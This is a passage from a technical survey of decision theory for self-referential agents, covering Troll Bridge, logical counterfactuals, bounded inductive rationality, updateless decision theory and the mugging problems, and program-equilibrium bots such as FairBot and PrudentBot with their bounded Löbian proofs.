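3. That sentence and B together imply that the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not cross.
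4. The agent's run is finite, so PA also proves that it does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves B, then crossing leads to −10, which means B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, so the agent does not cross.

It is reasonable for this agent not to cross, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent. But it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One reply is that the agent is right about itself, because only an agent with an inconsistent theory would ever find the proof it needs to cross. Demski grants that this defence has some force for an agent that relies on proofs, but an agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a small risk.

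Suppose the agent gives every theorem probability 1. If it gives either "I cross" or "I stay" probability 0, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stays if the two payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because "I cross" had probability 0.

Suppose the agent's theory proves B, and the agent crosses. Its expected payoff was −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it must have crossed because "I cross" had probability 0, not because of the comparison. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if the theory proves B, B is true, and by Löb's theorem the theory does prove B. The agent is then certain that crossing would give it −10, so it stays.

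Refusing to cross is a mistake, because the agent would have received 10 if it had crossed after an ordinary comparison. The same argument would lead it to refuse even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001 and it had thought an explosion extremely unlikely before finding the proof.

Epsilon-exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. Demski thinks that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. He has not proved this, and the result may depend on how quickly the inductor assigns high probability to what has been proved.

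Troll Bridge shows that an agent can go wrong by treating its own action as evidence about why it took that action. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the winning move, reasoning that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves. The agent needs the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule creates the dumb reason for crossing that the argument against crossing relies on.

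Evidential decision theory has an agent condition on its own action, which can go wrong even without self-referential proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that trades shares and will lose $150 million if a company scandal breaks, which has a 0.4% chance of happening. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows that the researcher works this way. When it receives the request, it therefore concludes that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal. An agent that always pays loses about $100.2 million on average, and one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

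### Logical counterfactuals

Causal decision theory avoids this blackmail. It represents the situation as a diagram of causes and effects, removes the arrows that lead into the agent's action, and works out what each action would cause. Since paying has no effect on the scandal, the agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein object that such a diagram treats the action as a single item, although it arises from many transistors or neurons, and that the method ignores logical connections that are not causal.

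One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent assumes that the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both programs therefore defect and get 1. But identical programs can't choose differently, so each would have got 2 if their shared code had made them cooperate.

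A logical counterfactual would describe what would follow if the program had a different output, including the effects on any copies or predictions of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) bases its theory on such counterfactuals. It calls two things subjunctively dependent when they depend on the same function, even if neither causes the other. An agent following the theory considers what would happen if its decision function gave each possible output, and so cooperates with its copy. It also does well in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent takes only the closed box because the prediction depends on its decision function.

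Schwarz disputes that this is the right goal. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes when both are transparent, because this guarantees an extra $1,000. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000, but Schwarz does not accept that this makes taking one box rational.

A more basic objection is that nobody has satisfactorily defined a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that if a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. A world where it outputs "defect" is no more possible than one where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If we add the false output to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that the agent gets 0 and that it gets 10. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals "does not yet exist".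 The *5-and-10* entry, last edited in March 2026, still presents the problem as how to construct one.

One proposal uses proof length to determine what would have happened if a false assumption had been true. Roughly, a consequence would have happened if it has a short proof from the assumption and any proof that the assumption is false is much longer. Eisenstat devised the example behind Troll Bridge to refute an idea of this kind. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action yields a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action yields 5. The proposal accepts a consequence that, intuitively, would not follow from the action.

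*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests giving up the search for one correct procedure. Many different counterfactual beliefs could be reasonable, as many different probabilities can be, if they satisfy some coherence conditions. An agent could then prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect crossing to go well, which blocks the Troll Bridge argument. This allows the agent to cross but doesn't require it to. Without suitable conditions, an agent could also believe that the $10 note would be worth nothing.

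Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answers seem obvious from outside. We can replace the agent in the five-and-ten problem with one that takes the $10, and see that the new agent gets $10. The original agent can't do this from inside the problem, because it doesn't observe how the universe would respond to a different agent.

### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids counterfactuals by using only the rewards an agent actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given.

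A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. In the main case, the hypotheses are all the programs that run within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The total reward from these tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the occasions when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

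The agent can therefore keep ignoring a better promise only if the hypothesis has broken its promises when tested.

This solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. Let the $10 be a reward of 1 and the $5 a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test yields that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be 1. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must tend to 1, so it takes the $10 almost every time. Garrabrant's wealthy trader could keep the $10 looking bad because nobody tested its bets, but here the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis that recommends the $10 without testing it.

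Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even one that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance per round tends to 0, which prevents lasting overestimation.

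The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it used only as much time as they do, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis and would therefore fail the coverage condition.

If an efficient program can calculate a lower bound on one option's reward in each round, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those bounds. The same holds for options with unpredictable rewards and a known mean. For example, an agent choosing between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of pi learns to take the 0.6, if no efficient method can predict the digits. The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the first version of Troll Bridge, with the rewards rescaled, it would learn to cross, because crossing is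 always rewarded.

The theory also handles a problem in which no logically omniscient agent can choose consistently. One option gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would take the first option would prefer the second, and if it knew it would take the second, it would prefer the first. The inductive agent learns that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes that option, and settles on the first.

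The agent may give up some reward by doing so. Suppose the second option's payoff depends on a separate run of the agent's program with its own random bits. An agent that takes the first option with probability 3/4 would average a reward of 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.56. The theory allows the agent to randomise but does not require it to do so well.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the usual standard for learning algorithms of minimising regret, the difference between the reward of the best option and the reward received. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes the first option with probability p. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking the second earns only 1/4 with no regret.

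The guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent may make any finite number of bad choices first. They are also weak in games against other agents. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theory also allows them to settle on rewards barely above those for mutual defection. Each is guaranteed only the best reward it could secure with a single fixed move. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, any fixed move can lose every time, so this guaranteed reward is just the reward for losing every round. The theory allows one player to win 99% of the rounds, even though the other could win half of them by choosing at random.

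The agent also considers only its reward from the current decision and ignores how its choices affect the decisions it will face later. If the researcher with the scandal repeated the blackmail, the agent would lose $100 million each time it paid and $150 million each time it refused. It would learn to pay, so the researcher would keep blackmailing it.

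## Whether to act on logical facts already learned

The agent in the scandal example pays once the researcher asks, although beforehand it would have wanted to be an agent that refuses. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. This rule is controversial even for coin tosses, and it is not clear how to define it for facts that an agent learns by calculating.

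### Paying after the coin has landed

The usual test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version in which Omega, who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

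Paying after the toss only loses $10, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so an agent that follows UDT pays.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* makes paying as unattractive as possible. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so it was very unlikely to land the other way.

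In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $100 to an agent that would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $90, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

A commenter on Nesov's post objected that a different being might reward agents for refusing. Suppose that with probability p the agent meets a being that gives $100 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and otherwise meets Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. This is compatible with UDT, but UDT's recommendation then depends on the prior probability the agent assigned to beings it never meets.

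### One action or a whole policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When the agent observes o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(u | my policy responds to o with a),

where u is the agent's utility. The expectation E uses the agent's prior, without updating on o. Dai later proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy π that maximises

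E(u | my policy is π)

and then takes whichever action π assigns to o. As McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent only has to do this calculation once if it remembers the result.

Demski and colleagues show the difference with an agent that presses either a red button or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

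UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers only the current press, so it needs a probability q that the other press is red. Red is then worth $5 × q and green is worth $10 × (1 − q), so it presses red if q is above 2/3. If q is above 2/3 in both rounds, it presses red twice and earns $5, and its prediction that the other press would be red is correct. This mistake depends on the agent knowing which round it is in. If the rounds looked identical, one choice would determine both presses and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

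However, UDT 1.1 has to compare a huge number of policies. With 30 possible observations and two actions for each, there are already about a billion. Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles every response in one big computation. They prefer UDT 1.0 and prove that, under assumptions that exclude coordination failures like this one, it has no reason to modify itself.

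Both versions also require the agent to have beliefs about computations, such as what Omega's prediction program will output if the agent's policy is to pay. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply these beliefs and left logical uncertainty as an open problem.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. The agent's designer can't calculate the digit, but by the time Omega asks, the agent can, and it finds that the digit is even.

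*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying, which runs as follows with these amounts.

1. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program to play Omega's game for it. The program will be able to calculate the digit, and the AI will receive the winnings.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so the AI is choosing a single bit.
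3. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even.
4. The AI gives each possibility probability 1/2 and bets on digits of pi as it would on coins. It accepts, because the bet is worth $45.
5. An agent that has no wish to replace itself with a different program must act as the program it would have written. It therefore pays, even with a proof that the digit is even.

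The post finds this conclusion startling, because to the agent it may feel like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

One objection to paying is that the agent could never have won. If the digit is even, it was even before anyone calculated it, so there is no possible world in which paying earns $100. A commenter on the 2012 post argued that a UDT agent uses ordinary observations to learn where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but uses mathematical discoveries to learn which worlds belong in the collection. The commenter thought that the agent should therefore refuse to pay.

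This objection seems weaker because Nesov's coin was deterministic. Given the way it was tossed, it could not have landed tails either, and the probability of 1/2 reflected only the agent's ignorance. Another commenter imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a calculation. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the answer. The cases still differ, because we can describe a world in which the coin was tossed slightly harder and landed tails, but not one in which an even digit of pi is odd.

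That difference also causes a problem for Omega. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must work out what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, but an agent that checks will find that it is odd. If Omega just runs the agent's program, an agent programmed to pay only if the digit is odd collects $100 when it is odd and loses nothing when it is even. The third step of the argument then fails, because the agent has a better option than either side of the bet.

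Omega could instead give the program a false result for the digit. The game is then well defined, but an agent that seems to find an even digit may be the copy that Omega is testing, which gives it an ordinary reason to pay. Another suggestion in the comments was for Omega to compare the lengths of two proofs, one that the agent pays if the digit is even and one that it doesn't. This relies on the idea about proof length and logical counterfactuals that Eisenstat's counterexample was meant to refute.

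The argument for paying also depends on when the agent would have made its commitment. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) holds that a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit, should agree to pay, and contrasts it with a "smart" one. An agent that had always found it obvious that the digit was even would never have accepted the bet. Real reasoners start out knowing almost nothing and gradually learn more, so UDT needs to specify which stage of ignorance to use when evaluating the commitment.

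### Early beliefs that are nearly arbitrary

The earliest stage is a bad choice because a logical inductor's prices can be almost anything at first. If its first price for "the digit is even" were 0.95, committing to pay would look like a loss of $4.50 on average, and the agent would refuse for no good reason.

The problem also arises outside games with Omega. An updateless agent designing a bridge could commit to following whatever its later calculations recommend, but it would judge that policy by its early beliefs. If it expected, based on those beliefs, to do better by ignoring the calculations, it would ignore them, however good they turned out to be.

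A sensible updateless agent should therefore use later information in most cases. Demski and colleagues use another version of counterfactual mugging to illustrate when it should. In this version, Omega's coin is biased, and every bias is equally likely. The agent watches several demonstration tosses before the toss that counts.

Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads given that demonstration. A policy of paying is worth $100 × (1 − h) − $10 × h, which is positive if h is below 10/11. After n tosses that all land heads, h is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This reaches 10/11 after nine heads, so the agent should refuse after ten. UDT 1.1 gets this right, acting as if it had updated on the demonstration but not on the final toss.

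Now suppose that on tails Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. Paying after any one demonstration then adds $50 to the expected reward and costs $10 × h, both multiplied by the probability of that demonstration. Since $10 × h is never more than $10, the agent should pay even after ten heads.

Demski and colleagues conclude that the evidence is irrelevant in this case and that the agent treats the coin as fair. This conclusion gives the right decision for these amounts, but it doesn't hold in general, because the cost still depends on h. If the reward were $15, paying would add only $7.50, and the agent should refuse when h is above 3/4.

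The general rule comes from splitting the expected utility of a choice φ according to what the agent might observe:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o), summed over the possible observations o.

If φ is a response to one observation and has almost no effect on the other terms or on the probabilities p(o | φ), the agent can ignore the rest of the sum and so act as if it had updated. In an example from Dai's 2009 post, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. Its prediction after two reds affects only its score in that situation, so the best policy predicts red with probability 3/8, the probability given by Bayes' theorem.

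Ideally, an agent would rely on a long calculation, as it would on the demonstration tosses, unless it had a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee this for a logical inductor.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why withholding all theorems from the agent doesn't keep its early beliefs about pi sensible but ignorant. A very short program prints the digits of pi, so a powerful inductor that favours simple patterns will predict them anyway and can't stay uncertain about the digit that Omega uses.

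*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running a logical inductor briefly to choose a policy for using the results of a much longer run. In the game with the digit, the short run could choose to pay before the digit had been computed. But if the run is too short, its probabilities are arbitrary, and if it is too long, they already reflect the digit. The post presents this as a workaround that is unlikely to give the insight a real solution would. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* instead relies on theorems about how much an agent would have earned with a different strategy, which requires a working theory of logical counterfactuals.

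### What counts as an observation

UDT needs a list of possible observations, because a policy assigns an action to each of them. For a camera, the list might contain every possible image. But an agent that spends an hour thinking about pi changes its beliefs without receiving any new input, so a list of inputs doesn't capture what it has learned. A list of the facts it knows isn't enough either, because two agents that know the same facts may have drawn different conclusions from them.

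Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to each possible state of belief. The agent then needs a probability for each state. But on any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that lists all those prices is much longer than any of the priced sentences, so the inductor has no meaningful price for it.

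We could have the inductor use more computation on longer sentences. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* raises the worry that beliefs that are supposed to stay fixed would then reflect the extra computation. It also points out that traders' orders can depend on the price of any other sentence, so the inductor can't compute one price in isolation.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe, deals with the long sentences directly. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. Sentences that traders buy or sell are "small", and all others are "large". The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the prices of large sentences, so Eisenstat can choose them. He uses large sentences of the form "tomorrow's price list is Q", with prices rounded so that only finitely many lists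 are possible, and imposes two conditions.

- Given that tomorrow's list is Q, today's probability for any sentence φ is φ's price in Q.
- Today's price of φ is the average of its prices in the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose the price of φ is 0.60 today and will be either 0.90 or 0.30 tomorrow. The two lists must each have probability 1/2, because 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. If the price then rises to 0.90, the change is an ordinary Bayesian update on the observation "today's list is the one where the price of φ is 0.90". This gives UDT an observation to use, even though the agent has only been thinking.

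But the inductor can also meet both conditions in a much less useful way, by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average is then automatically right, but the inductor has given probability 0 to every price change that actually happens. Its small beliefs probably don't share this certainty, so they conflict with its large ones. An updateless agent that took the large beliefs seriously would see no point in planning for what it might learn.

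The construction also doesn't determine what the agent should believe about the consequences of its own policy. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions to address this. Expected values should add up properly even for large sentences, and confidence that something holds for every x should carry over to each particular x, however long its description. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work.

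Soto, Demski and Alex Appel (2023) had already tried adding conditions to logical induction in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. They found enough conditions to specify a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues write that it is "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a theorem that such an agent would keep its own decision rule. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the project. He thinks a fully satisfactory implementation is unlikely to exist, and warns against assuming that superintelligent agents would automatically be updateless.

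A compromise would be to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would then pay when Omega uses a coin, but refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent has already calculated. It would never have to defer to an earlier version of itself that had done almost no calculation. But if it foresaw the digit version of the game before calculating the digit, it would want to write a successor that pays. UDT was supposed to make such commitments unnecessary, but the compromise still needs them for logical facts. Without one, the agent loses the $45 whenever it learns the digit before it hears about the game.

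## Programs that read each other's source code

Omega can reward an agent for what it would have done because Omega predicts the agent perfectly. Two programs that can read each other's source code are both in Omega's position, since each can try to predict the other's move before choosing its own. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before: each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

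The programmers are also playing a game, in which each chooses a program to submit. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither programmer could do better by changing only their own.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, which it can obtain by quining. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two copies get 2 each. If a programmer replaces one copy with any other program, the remaining copy defects and the replacement gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

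Tennenholtz used comparisons of this kind to prove a folk theorem for other games. According to the theorem, program equilibria can give players any payoffs they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone adds a comment to one copy, or translates it into another programming language, the two versions defect against each other. The programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on it. A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written.

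### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it has a proof that the other does, so neither seems able to start. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

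1. ⊢ □A → B, by the definition of the second FairBot.
2. ⊢ □B → A, by the definition of the first.
3. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
5. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ A and B, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do with proofs, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in different theories, if both theories include enough of PA to carry out the argument.

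FairBot also avoids a problem with causal reasoning. It cooperates once it has proved that the other program will cooperate, even though it seems that it could then gain by defecting, since its choice can no longer affect the other program. A program that defected at that point would have different code from FairBot's, and the other program, having read that code, might not cooperate with it. No program can get 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

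### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and take the payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and illustrate it with the common cold. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

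Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.)

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition because PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot therefore defects. PA+1 can carry out this reasoning but PA cannot, because PA can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in PA. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the argument for two FairBots applies again. It applies to two PrudentBots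 for the same reason.

Each cell gives the payoff of the program on the left, then that of the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards a third program. Suppose a program instead bases its action only on what PA proves about the opponent's action towards it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The program can't distinguish the two, so it cooperates with both.

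PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table, but no program is best against all opponents. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

### Proof searches with a length limit

Barasz and colleagues treat these programs as formulas of arithmetic, so FairBot defects if no proof exists. A real program can't search infinitely many proofs before it acts. It can search for proofs of at most k characters and defect if it finds none, but then Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, because each step of the argument makes the proofs longer.

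In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that does apply to bounded agents. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose a theory proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem needs four assumptions.

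- The theory can describe every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- Proofs can use abbreviations, so they need to write out a long expression only once.
- The limit f(k) grows fast enough. If a sentence has a proof of ℓ characters, let E(ℓ) be the number of characters the theory needs to prove that such a proof exists. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c × log k) for every constant c.

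The proof follows Löb's. Let L(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). A single argument of fixed length proves L(k) for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k this gives a proof of L(k) within the limit g(k), and L(k) then implies p(k).

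For two FairBots with limit k, let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. The program's definition guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, p(k) is true. By the theorem, the two therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, if each program's proof limit increases with the length of its opponent's code. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, and Levine lists finding it for a specific proof system as an open problem.

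Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty on what two such FairBots would do, and around 95% expected them to defect. The paper also studies the reverse program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot with the actions swapped, since a proof now leads to defection.

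An exhaustive search is too slow to be practical, because with 50 possible characters there are about 10^1699 strings of length 1,000. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works only if the programmers anticipated roughly what kind of opponent their program would meet, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility.

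### Checking the theory by machine

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory of length-limited programs in Lean 4, a proof assistant. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

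The machine-checked results include the bounded version of Löb's theorem for one specific proof system, and the cooperation of two FairBots. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E(ℓ) grows only in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls far below k. However, (log₂ k)^16 is larger than k until k passes 10^32. They also did not use abbreviations.

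Critch and colleagues define a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, which contradicts Critch and colleagues' claim that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" has a proof that is only slightly longer, because its condition is false. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. Since a short proof of its defection would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 for the same reason.

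They also proved that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had conjectured but could not prove. The proof system has one symbol for each action, and its axioms treat the two symbols identically, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns FairBot into CUPOD and vice versa, so the two must take opposite actions against each other. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

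Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters, but the length-limited PrudentBot remains a problem. It has to prove that FairBot will fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and that proof may be longer than PrudentBot's search allows. A similar limit applies to a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, of k characters or fewer, that it defects. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate and the proof false, so it finds none and defects. Its search fails exactly when it defects, so the failure has no proof of k characters or fewer either.

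Whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot under a common limit depends on how many symbols the system needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. If it needs more than about k symbols, PrudentBot defects in both cases. Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer to this question, which also leaves open the outcomes of 9 of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs they studied.

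### Running the opponent instead

A program could avoid proofs by running its opponent's code and copying the result, but two programs that did this would call each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple fix in 2019. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's code against its own and copies the result. When two copies meet, each run either ends or starts another, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and all the others copy it.

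The program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. DefectBot then gets 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.1 if ε is 0.05. That is still well below the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulating the opponent because it is easy to implement and works on programs that are hard to analyse. It may be impossible in practice to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, but anyone with a copy can run it. FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, defects against such a network. Critch and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because it rewards programmers for making cooperation easy to verify. That seems right if programmers can choose how to build their programs, but the incentive doesn't help with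 networks that already exist.

Oesterheld's program works badly with three players. Each run starts two others with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9 new runs on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw random numbers until one is below ε. If T numbers came before it, the program acts as though T rounds of a repeated game had already taken place. It works out what happened in those rounds by running all the programs with some of the random numbers removed, which puts them in earlier rounds. No chain of runs can be longer than T, and the program can identify who defected first. The number of runs still grows exponentially with T, so the program has to store and reuse results.

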